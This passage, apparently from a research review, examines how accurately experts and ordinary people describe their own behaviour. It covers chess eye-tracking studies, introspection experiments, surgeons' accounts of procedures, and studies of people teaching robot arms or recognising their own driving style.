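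Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives the player feedback. A player who works out the consequences sees that the move fails and has a reason to try something else, whereas a move that works reasonably well gives no such reason. But blunders don't always prompt players to find a better move. One of the problems in the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues had a familiar move that led by force to a lost game, and it produced the lowest scores of the four, with only 13% of Candidate Masters finding the best move. Perhaps the loss there was harder to foresee, so players had less reason to look for another move.

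Sheridan and Reingold also interviewed their players afterwards, and in this case the players' accounts broadly matched their eye movements. Most recalled considering the familiar move first, and the eye tracker showed that experts had looked at that corner within an average of 0.4 seconds and novices within 0.7 seconds. The nine experts who found the best move said they had ruled out the checkmate and then looked at the rest of the board, which fits their eye movements. Two experts and four novices who had chosen the familiar move had not ruled out checkmate there, and one of the experts acknowledged that this was a mistake. Their misjudgment of the position doesn't mean they were wrong about their own thinking.

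The interview made accurate recall easier, because the players had each position in front of them with the important corner outlined. It also focused on what they had thought about that corner, not on how widely they had searched. The experiment is therefore good independent evidence that people who settle on a familiar solution keep looking at it, but not that they misreport their search. The eye-tracking evidence for misreporting still comes only from the five players in the smothered mate experiment.

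### How much gaze reveals about thought

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point, which is a good clue to what they are attending to but doesn't capture everything they see. This matters particularly in chess. *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, by Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), found that experts take in a much larger area around the point they are looking at than weaker players do, as long as the pieces are arranged realistically. In a simpler task, spotting whether a king was in check, experts also looked more often at the spaces between pieces.

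In the smothered mate position, the squares for the two wins are close together. Two of the squares needed for the shorter win, g7 and h7, touch g8, which belongs to the smothered mate, and h6 touches g5. A Candidate Master looking at g8 could probably see what was on h7. We can't conclude from the gaze data alone that the players never saw those squares or never thought of the shorter win. Sheridan and Reingold avoided much of this problem by putting the best move in a different part of the board.

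The total time spent looking at an area can also be misleading. Sheridan and Reingold found that the experts who chose the best move visited the familiar corner more often than those who chose the familiar move, though each visit was short. Judging from the interviews, some who chose the best move seem to have been working out how it would later help their pieces in that corner. Someone measuring only total time could mistake this for an inability to let go of the first idea, so Sheridan and Reingold recommend counting visits too.

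It is also hard to tell whether players missed the solution because of where they looked, or looked there because they hadn't thought of the solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet argue that the familiar idea directs attention to the squares that fit it and keeps the player from noticing anything else. But a player who has not thought of moving the queen to h6 has little reason to study h7. The control group turned to the key squares only shortly before they announced the solution, which would fit either explanation.

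The case for a mistaken self-report rests on more than gaze, so it doesn't depend on settling this. The players said they had searched, but they missed a three-move win that they could find when the familiar one was gone, and their eyes stayed mostly on the familiar squares. Each fact alone could have another explanation. For example, a player might search widely and still fail, or keep looking at one area while thinking about another. Together, the facts make it likely that the players searched much more narrowly than they believed.

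### From chess experts to robot teachers

The players in these experiments were choosing their own moves, not teaching a robot or another person. Researchers had designed the positions to trap them, and most positions in a real game contain no such trap. Experts rely on the familiar solution because it is usually a good place to start.

Some lessons should still apply outside chess, because they depend on little that is specific to the game. One is that people who are skilled at a task and sincere can still misjudge how they are doing it. The Candidate Masters were both skilled and sincere, and they were describing a search they had just done. If an expert welder says that she considered other ways to guide a robot's arm and that hers is the best, her statement is evidence of what she believes, but much weaker evidence that she examined the alternatives.

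The trouble is also likely to be greatest where the expert's usual method works fairly well. A teacher who drops the part during a demonstration has an obvious reason to reconsider, but one who uses five movements where three would be enough gets no such warning. A robot that treats the teacher's action as correct can't warn the teacher either.

The chess results don't indicate how often expert robot teachers overlook a better method. Even within chess, the percentages varied greatly with the strength of the player and the difficulty of the problem. Many robot tasks also have no single best answer to compare the teacher's with, and an apparent missed shortcut may be a deliberate choice, such as a slower path that keeps the arm away from people.

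Applying the explanation to people who teach robots is an even larger extrapolation. A chess player studies a still board and makes one decision, while a robot's teacher watches a moving machine, responds repeatedly, and can see the result of each response. These differences could help teachers notice a poor method, or leave them too busy to look for another. Someone who demonstrates by hand also relies on movement skills that chess doesn't test. Bilalić and colleagues point out that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that expert table tennis players adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. These examples indicate that experts can closely control fast, practised movements, but not how well they can describe them.

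Similar effects may occur outside chess. The same paper cites accidents in which experienced operators, such as controllers at nuclear power stations, kept to a practised routine after a malfunction had made it unsuitable. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image sometimes miss a second, but Sheridan and Reingold caution that the reasons are controversial and offer biased attention as only one possibility. These cases make it more plausible that expert robot teachers get stuck on familiar methods. They provide less evidence about whether the teachers would misdescribe what they had done, a question better addressed by the wider research on introspection and by studies of people who teach machines.

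The control position suggests a practical way to examine a human teacher's method without relying on the teacher's account of it. The researchers made the familiar win impossible and learned that the players could then find the shorter one. A robotics team could similarly place a harmless obstacle across the path a demonstrator normally uses and record what they do instead. If the new path is better, the team has found an alternative that the demonstrator could use but might never have mentioned in an interview.

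## How accurate are people's reports of their own behaviour?

The chess players who overstated their search were describing a short period of thought about an unusual position. Psychologists have compared what people say with what they do in many other settings, including shops and hospitals. People are fairly good at reporting what they were attending to and what mattered to them in a deliberate choice. They are much worse at identifying what caused a choice, describing every step of a well-practised skill, or estimating how much they did something.

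### Explaining the causes of a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study it reports, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

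People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

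Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer questions about why they did something from a general theory of what usually causes what. Their best evidence is that people who only read or heard about an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. These people had no memory of taking part to consult, so the participants may not have consulted theirs either. Similarly, a welder who says she slowed the robot's arm because the part was fragile may be giving the reason anyone would give.

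People can also fail to notice that they have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views, and some shifted towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion. If people who teach robots do the same, a teacher who becomes stricter over an hour could sincerely say that her standard had not changed.

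Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong overall. Their own predictions about which details would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also compared groups, which makes it hard to tell which individuals were mistaken. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which was intended to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the pairs as a reason and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an intended answer would have done so anyway, and for them the stated reason may have been true.

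### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of these findings but attributed them to the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report only what they paid attention to, and they do it best while the information is still in short-term memory, which a new task can clear within seconds. Someone who thinks aloud during a task voices what is already on their mind. If they report afterwards, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, so they lose detail and sometimes recall a similar event instead. People asked for reasons often have to work out an answer, because the question concerns something they never paid attention to.

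By this standard, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed could hardly have produced accurate reports. In some, researchers asked participants why they had behaved differently from people in another group, or how they would have reacted under other conditions. Participants could not have remembered the answer to either question. In other studies, researchers waited too long before asking, or asked for a summary of many trials.

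The two sides interpret one experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it said the idea had come all at once, so they may have had no intermediate steps to remember.

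This doesn't explain everything Maier found. He first gave some people a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, and then gave them the helpful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any part. The useless hint looked more like the solution, which made it a plausible cause.

Reports can be extremely accurate when people are describing a conscious rule and do so immediately. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated their rule on each trial. Where they put the card differed from where they had said they would put it in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

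Thinking aloud would still be a poor research method if it changed how people did the task. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every kind of reporting tended to slow people down. A person teaching a robot may therefore teach better when she explains each correction than when she works in silence, which would mislead researchers about how she normally teaches. She may also not have time to speak if the robot moves as quickly as the arm in the cup task.

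People's commentary can be incomplete even when giving it doesn't change their performance. Ericsson and Simon note that people say less when a task is demanding, and may never mention steps they have repeated often enough to do automatically. Reports given afterwards usually leave out more. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people reported more, and revealed more about the steps of their decisions, when they spoke while deciding than when they spoke afterwards.

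Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people know their sensations, their plans and the focus of their attention, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The chess players seem to have misjudged the focus of their attention, which makes them a difficult case for both sides.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give a reason that could not be true. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

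Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Even when the faces looked quite different and participants had unlimited time, they immediately noticed at most 27% of the switches. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

Some participants justified the switched choice with a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These explanations can't have described the original decision. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman they were now shown looked solemn, so they had retained some trace of that decision. Many answers were too general to assign to either face.

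Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between people's explanations of choices they had made and their explanations of choices that had been switched. An interviewer therefore can't assume that a confident, detailed answer is true. If a robotics team accidentally plays a teacher the wrong recording, she could fluently explain a correction she never made.

Participants may have noticed the switch but been too polite or embarrassed to mention it. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled this out. A more serious limitation is that the experimenter gave people false evidence about their own choice, which rarely happens in everyday life, and little depended on which face they had picked. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation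 of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Choice blindness proves that ordinary people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

The same research group later induced the reverse error in participants. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. Participants were very confident in rejecting it, and the mistake changed their later preferences.

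### Reporting what mattered in a deliberate choice

A recent set of studies is much more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed in nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used, such as considering only the most important attribute.

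The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices themselves and compared them with each person's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes than about how much each attribute had mattered.

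Morris and colleagues think earlier research underestimated people partly because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together, which only 40% of their participants did.

Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this, since they expected accurate reports when the real causes are noticeable and plausible. But they thought such accuracy came from good guesswork, which an outsider could match. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people all of a participant's choices and paying them to infer the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, which suggests people have some private knowledge of how they decide.

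The results are compatible with the stockings experiment. The home-hunters chose between listed attributes and were then asked about the same list, whereas nobody shopping for stockings was thinking about left and right. A robot's user may therefore be reliable about whether speed matters more to them than smooth motion, but unreliable about what made them press "bad" at a particular moment.

### Do experts leave out 70% of their decisions?

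People who design training often repeat the claim that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a task. The claim comes from research on cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that draw out the steps and judgments behind a skill. The closest match is *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012). Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. One gave a cognitive task analysis interview, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and four described the procedure from memory. Those four left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

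The same paper also reports that the interview was "approximately 70% more complete and accurate" than the other descriptions. This figure is easily confused with the share of decisions that a description omits. A description that covers 30% of the decisions omits 70% of them, but one that is 70% more complete would cover only 51%.

Two other studies produced similar figures. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The surgeons mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points on a checklist, omitting about 65% on average. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency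 opening in the front of the neck to let a patient breathe, left out 73% of the decisions.

| Procedure | Experts who described it | Decisions omitted | Actions omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 | 57%, 75% and 62% | 39%, 54% and 50% |
| Femoral artery shunt | 9 | nearly 70% | – |
| Cricothyrotomy | 3 | 73% | 51% |

The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks. They cover 15 experts in total, Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan worked on both earlier papers, and the third study took place at their university. The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so that percentage is based on just 15 opportunities to mention a decision. The length of the colonoscopy checklist is also uncertain, because Sullivan and colleagues give it as 14 points in one place and 16 in another.

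A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as an omission. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted list of decisions for a colonoscopy, so they built one from later interviews with the same three surgeons. A surgeon lost marks for leaving out anything on the combined list, even if only a colleague considered it essential. Some items apply only to certain patients. For example, the list included the choice between a hot and a cold snare (a wire loop for removing growths), but a surgeon who found no growths had little reason to mention it.

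Sullivan and colleagues believe that experts omit steps because long practice has made them automatic, and that experts have "literally lost access" to these steps. The claim of lost access is probably too strong, because experts in the cricothyrotomy study described 44% of all steps unprompted and 66% with prompts. Some of the recovered steps may be reconstructions, though, since a surgeon who faces probing questions can work out what she must have decided, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants worked out what must have influenced them.

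The fuller accounts seem to help learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to an ordinary cricothyrotomy lesson or one based on such interviews. Those given the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the procedure on a model, compared with 15.14 for the others. However, the two groups had different instructors, and the researchers based the scoring checklist on the same interviews as the lesson, which gave the group taught from them an advantage.

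Surgeons probably leave out many of their decisions, perhaps more than half, when they describe a procedure, but there is little basis for applying the 70% figure to experts in general. The figure also doesn't cover physical actions. The surgeons omitted about half of these, and they often said what to do without saying how. In the cricothyrotomy study, they explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. A robot that learned from such an account would lack many of the movement details that a demonstration records.

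### Comparing self-reports with logs

A log gives a more direct check than a list of essential steps, because it records what the person did. Phones and websites have made such comparisons common. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, combined 106 results from these comparisons. The correlation between self-reported and logged use was only about 0.38, which means the two measures share about 14% of their variation. The amounts people reported were also rarely accurate.

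Inaccurate answers and a weak correlation between reported and actual phone use are separate problems. If everyone reported exactly twice their real use, every answer would be wrong, but the correlation would be 1 and a researcher could recover the truth by halving the answers. With a correlation of 0.38, no such simple correction will work, because a person who reports more use than someone else may well have used their phone less.

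Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about things like losing control, matched the logs even less well, with a correlation of about 0.25. Not all of this mismatch is error, because someone can feel that an hour a day is too much, and a log can't disprove that. Logs can also be wrong, since they may miss a second device or count a video that nobody is watching.

The 0.38 isn't directly comparable with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for homes. Parry and colleagues looked at whether people who report doing more than others actually do more, while Morris and colleagues looked at whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to them. It makes sense that the second question is easier, because people have some reason to know their priorities when they choose a home, but few count the minutes they spend on their phones. Someone teaching a robot is in a similar position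 to the phone users if asked how many of the robot's moves she marked, or how many seconds late she was.

### Which questions people answer well

The errors in these studies fall into four kinds. Each tends to result from a particular type of question, and people would often answer a different question more accurately.

| Kind of error | Question that invites it | Question that people answer better |
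|---|---|---|
| Omission | "How do you do this task?" | "What are you thinking now?" or a specific question about one step |
| Invented reason | "Why did you do that?" | "What were you paying attention to?", asked immediately |
| Flattering bias | "Did the people watching affect you?" | One where no answer makes the person look better |
| Poor quantification | "How often did you do it?" | "Which of these mattered more to you?" |

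Flattering bias is the hardest of the four to isolate. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when there were more witnesses. Participants persistently denied that the other witnesses had influenced them, however the researchers phrased the question. The denial looks like self-flattery, because admitting the influence would have been embarrassing, but a mistaken theory of helping probably explains at least part of it. People who had only heard about the experiments also predicted that witnesses would not affect their own behaviour or other people's, and they had no reason to protect a stranger's reputation.

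Omissions affect the accuracy of the rest of a person's report less than other errors do. A surgeon who forgets to mention half of her decisions may describe the other half correctly, and an interviewer who knows the account is incomplete can ask for more or watch her work. Errors in estimating amounts can partly cancel out across a large group if some people guess too high and others too low, but this is little help to a robot with one user.

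Invented reasons are dangerous because they are hard to detect. They can be as confident and detailed as true ones, and several people may independently give the same one. If five welders all say that they slow the arm near fragile parts, they may agree only because they share an idea of what a careful welder does. Asking more welders would not settle the question, but a log of the arm's speed near fragile and sturdy parts could at least show whether they slow down as they say.

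## Do people who teach or demonstrate to machines do what they say they do?

What people say about how they teach or demonstrate to machines only partly matches what they do. After giving feedback to a robot arm, people judged fairly well how generous they had been, but their accounts of how late, strict and accurate they had been did not clearly match the log. In driving simulators, about half of the people who rode in a car that copied their driving failed to recognise the driving as their own. People who had become better at steering a robot arm did not report finding it easier. These experiments had only 10 to 32 participants each, and their conclusions depend a lot on how the researchers measured what people said and did.

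### Five attributes of feedback

Huang and colleagues used their literature review to build a model of feedback with five attributes: frequency, delay, accuracy, bias and strictness. They looked for attributes that non-experts could understand, because they planned to ask people to describe their own feedback in the same terms.

Calculating the attributes from a log first required matching button presses to the robot's actions. A press counted towards an action if it came between the action's start and one second after its end. If someone pressed several times, the action counted as approved or disapproved according to the majority of presses, and a tie counted as no feedback.

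In the formulas below, N is the number of actions. For each action i, fᵢ is +1 if the teacher approved, −1 if she disapproved and 0 if she gave no feedback. The robot's action is aᵢ, and âᵢ is the action a fully trained policy would have chosen. The rank rᵢ runs from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best, so the five actions in the cup task have ranks 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Suppose the arm makes ten moves, five of which are the best available. A teacher approves of those five and of one second-best move. She disapproves of two moves, one ranked worst and one second worst, and gives no feedback on the other two. On average, she presses the button 0.7 seconds after a move starts.

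| Attribute | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that received feedback | #(fᵢ ≠ 0) / N | 0.8 |
| Delay | Time from the start of the latest action to the press | average over all presses | 0.7 s |
| Accuracy | Share of all actions that received correct feedback | #(fᵢ correct) / N | 0.7 |
| Bias | Approval compared with how often the robot deserved it (0.5 is neutral) | ½ + ½ [#(fᵢ = +1)/N − #(aᵢ = âᵢ)/N] | 0.55 |
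| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn approval | ½ [mean rᵢ of approved actions + mean (1 − rᵢ) of disapproved actions] | 0.92 |

This teacher got seven of her eight marks right (88%), but her accuracy is 0.7 because the two moves she ignored count against her. If asked how accurate she had been, she might reasonably think of the 88%.

A more serious problem with the strictness formula is that it can give very strict and very lenient teachers the same score. Suppose the robot takes each of its five actions once. A very strict teacher, who approves only of the best action, scores ½ (1 + 0.625), or 0.81. A very lenient teacher, who disapproves only of the worst, scores ½ (0.625 + 1), which is also 0.81. The formula is better at measuring whether a teacher tells good actions from bad ones than how good an action must be for her to approve of it. So people whose ratings of their own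 strictness don't match their scores aren't necessarily wrong.

### Comparing the sliders with the log

Huang and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 34 on a university campus and excluded two who had not followed the instructions. Almost all the recruits had little or no experience with robots. After ten minutes of practice, each person gave feedback on ten runs of the cup task.

Participants then set a slider for each attribute to make a simulated oracle imitate them, while a screen showed the oracle's feedback on each of the arm's moves. This method is better than an ordinary questionnaire because people could see the effect of each setting instead of having to put a number on their behaviour from memory.

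The sliders and the formulas defined the attributes slightly differently. For example, the bias slider set how often the oracle would skip praise or criticism, whereas the formula compared the amount of praise with the number of good moves. The researchers therefore ranked people by their claimed and measured values and compared the two rankings, rather than the exact values, using Spearman's rank correlation. For delay, the correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, so that the person who claimed the longest delay really had the longest, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

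| Attribute | Rank correlation | p-value | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.634 | .002 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 0.332 | .131 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Delay | −0.154 | .494 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| Strictness | −0.011 | .962 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two orders were unrelated. Only the result for bias is statistically significant, and it would remain so after correcting for the four tests. The confidence intervals, calculated from the correlations and the number of participants, show roughly which true correlations fit the data.

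People who thought they had been generous with approval usually had been. Everyone judged runs from the same five recordings, so a person's bias depended mainly on how many moves they approved of. People can sense this without counting, much as they can say which features of a home mattered most to them. Participants found bias and strictness slightly harder to set than the other attributes, so how easy a slider was to set was a poor guide to how well it would match the log. One participant knew they leaned towards praise but "did not pay attention to how biased I am".

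Some of the settings were implausibly good. Eight of the 22 participants put their accuracy at 0.99 or more. Seven put their delay at a hundredth of a second or less, which is too short to see where the arm is going and press a button. But the sliders started at the settings of a perfect oracle, so some of these people may have left a slider near its starting point because they had no clear idea where to move it. The researchers could have measured the effect of the starting point by giving half of the participants poor settings to start from.

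The frequency slider also couldn't go below one signal per action, the usual rate for an oracle, so about half of the participants had no way to report that they had given feedback less often. Thirteen people chose the lowest setting, and five said in interviews that they might have gone lower. The formula caps measured frequency at 1, so the slider and the log overlapped only at that value. Huang and colleagues sensibly did not calculate a correlation for frequency, so the study doesn't show whether people know how often they give feedback.

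### What 22 people can and cannot show

With 22 people, a rank correlation has to be about 0.42 or larger to be statistically significant. If people know their own accuracy as teachers about as well as they know their own phone use, where self-reports and logs had a correlation of 0.38, a study of this size would not find a significant correlation about six times in ten.

The confidence interval for the accuracy result ranges from no self-knowledge to quite good self-knowledge, so the result doesn't show that people had no idea how accurate they were. The interval also overlaps so much with the one for bias that we can't be sure people judge their bias any better than their accuracy.

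The result for delay is more informative because its interval extends only to about 0.3, which counts against the idea that the slowest teachers generally know they are the slowest. Even for delay, though, so many people chose almost the same very low setting that there was little difference between them to rank.

Poor measurement can also hide a real match, since random errors tend to pull a correlation towards zero. Under the matching rule, a press early in one move could also count towards the move before it, which would add error to the measurement of every attribute except delay. Accuracy meant agreement with the trained policy, so approving of a different but equally good move would count as an error, even though a participant who did so was not wrong to set her accuracy to 1.

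Some participants had also changed how they taught, which a single slider setting can't represent. One said they tolerated bad attempts to catch the ball at first, then gave more negative feedback to push the robot to catch it faster. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes differences between people but not changes in how one person teaches.

The study gives robotics teams good reason to measure a teacher's delay instead of asking about it. That is a concern for methods such as the one by Zhu, Meger and Dudek, which relies on people's reports of how late they stepped in. But the two kinds of delay differ, because pressing a button half a second late is mostly a matter of reaction time, while a person who lets a robot drift for ten seconds before taking over may well remember having waited.

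### Drivers who did not recognise their own driving

People might describe their button presses poorly because most of them find the task unfamiliar. Driving is a better test in this respect, because most drivers have years of practice and some opinion of how they drive. It can also provide demonstrations, since a self-driving car could learn its owner's style from recordings of the owner driving.

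Basu and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. The students drove a 9.6-mile route as they would on real roads, including how they treated speed limits. On a later day, they rode as passengers through four situations, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning left at traffic lights. In each situation they experienced four driving styles in random order: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers did not tell them that one was their own.

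After each ride, participants rated how much they would like to use that style every day and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at an intersection.

Between 46% and 67% of participants, depending on the situation, failed to identify their own driving style as the one most like theirs. One participant, riding in a recording of their own driving, thought the car had left "more than I would have probably". Across all four situations, the defensiveness of the style people thought was theirs correlated at 0.40 with that of their actual style and at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred. Between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own.

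Participants judged their own driving somewhat better than chance; someone who picked one of the four styles at random would be wrong 75% of the time. The correlation of 0.40 is weak, but about the same as the one for phone use.

The correlations are also less certain than they look, because the roughly 60 data points came from only 15 people, who each judged four situations. Someone who misjudges their style in one situation may well do so in the next, so the data contain less information than 60 separate people would provide. With only one data point per person, a correlation of 0.40 would not have been statistically significant. The correlation of 0.86 would still have been significant, but it doesn't show whether people like a style because it seems familiar or call it theirs because they like it.

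The researchers also deliberately made it harder for people to recognise their own driving. In pilot tests, some people had done so from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. So the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the order of the situations, and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble on the expressway. These changes were reasonable, because otherwise people might have recognised the simulator's faults instead of their own habits, but they may also have removed some real clues. There was also no sense of motion, and watching a drive from the passenger seat feels different from steering.

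Participants misjudged their own driving in different directions. In two of the four situations, several thought they drove more defensively than they had, and in another, several thought they drove slightly more aggressively. If self-flattery were the only cause, most of the errors should have gone in the same direction. The overall preference for defensive driving also varied by situation, and preferred and actual style differed by a statistically significant amount in only two. Drivers may therefore have a general picture of their own driving that is more accurate for some manoeuvres than for others.

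### Later driving experiments

The closest later test is *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), which used a much more realistic simulator, with a complete car interior on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out because of motion sickness. The other 32 drove a winding rural road, supposedly to learn the route, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The participants then rode along the same road in a car that replayed their own steering, and in others that drove passively, sportily or always in the middle of the lane.

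After each ride, participants chose one of four descriptions: "passive", "like on rails", "similar to mine" or "sportive".

| How the car drove | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sportily | 79.9% |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 48.4% |
| Passively | 45.3% |
| In the middle of the lane | 34.4% |

So about half of the answers for the replays were wrong, within the range Basu and colleagues found. When asked at the end, only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised their own driving, while 59% had noticed some similarity and 23% had noticed none. Poor self-knowledge seems to be only part of the explanation, because the table shows that people were no better at identifying the passive car or the one in the middle of the lane. They may have had trouble telling the calmer styles apart. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so they had only the steering to go by.

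Participants rated replays of their own steering lower than the passive car, with average comfort ratings of 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Haselberger and colleagues say their results support the idea that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But this comparison groups the ratings by how the car actually drove, not by how participants described its driving. It shows that people often prefer calmer steering than their own, but it doesn't show that they prefer steering they mistake for their own.

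In the same experiment, people reacted to something they had hardly noticed. The passive car moved aside by up to about 22 centimetres for oncoming trucks, while the lane-centred car did not move aside. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed differences in how the cars responded to traffic. Yet participants were less relaxed in the lane-centred car when a truck approached than when none did, and about equally relaxed in the passive car either way. Haselberger and colleagues conclude that people perceived the adjustment subconsciously. Passengers asked what they liked about the passive car might never mention it.

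In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) got results more favourable to drivers' self-knowledge. They trained a network that could imitate individual drivers on a simulated highway and make each person's style more aggressive or more cautious. Twenty-four people rode in cars that used these versions. On average, they rated the imitation as about as aggressive as themselves, the cautious version as less aggressive and the aggressive version as more aggressive.

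This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two experiments, because the task was easier. Participants compared one broad quality with their own driving rather than picking their own style out of several. A person might know that she drives fairly assertively but fail to recognise a particular lane change as hers. The ratings also describe the group, so some individuals could have judged themselves badly while the average looked right.

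Schrum and colleagues found that participants tended to rate cars they thought were similar to themselves as more trustworthy, intelligent and competent, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.34. These ratings differ from a direct question about preference, so they aren't a strict test of the 0.86 in the earlier study. They still suggest that the link between familiarity and preference may be weaker in general. Preferences also varied between people, with more than 20% preferring the aggressive version to the imitation and more than 25% preferring the cautious one.

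According to *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, people gave replays of their own drives more negative feedback in urban settings than in rural ones. So a driver may not want a car to copy her style everywhere, even if she knows that style perfectly.

### What a survey of 352 people could not detect

Sending out a questionnaire is much easier than recording people driving. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, with questions on topics such as speed, changing lanes and overtaking. Each answer scored 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. For example, someone who said they usually drove more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway scored 1 for that question.

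Participants gave themselves an average score of 0.482 and gave the car they wanted a score of 0.381. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that most people want a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves. For example, they suggest that a driver who scores 0.5 should get a car that scores about 0.4.

The survey is good evidence that people want a car to be calmer than they say they are. But it contains no measurements of how anyone drove, so it can't show whether people want a car to be calmer than they really are. The same average answers could come from three very different groups of drivers:

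| Described driving | Wanted driving | Actual driving | What people want from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 | Somewhat calmer driving than their own |
| 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.60 | Much calmer driving than their own |
| 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | The way they already drive |

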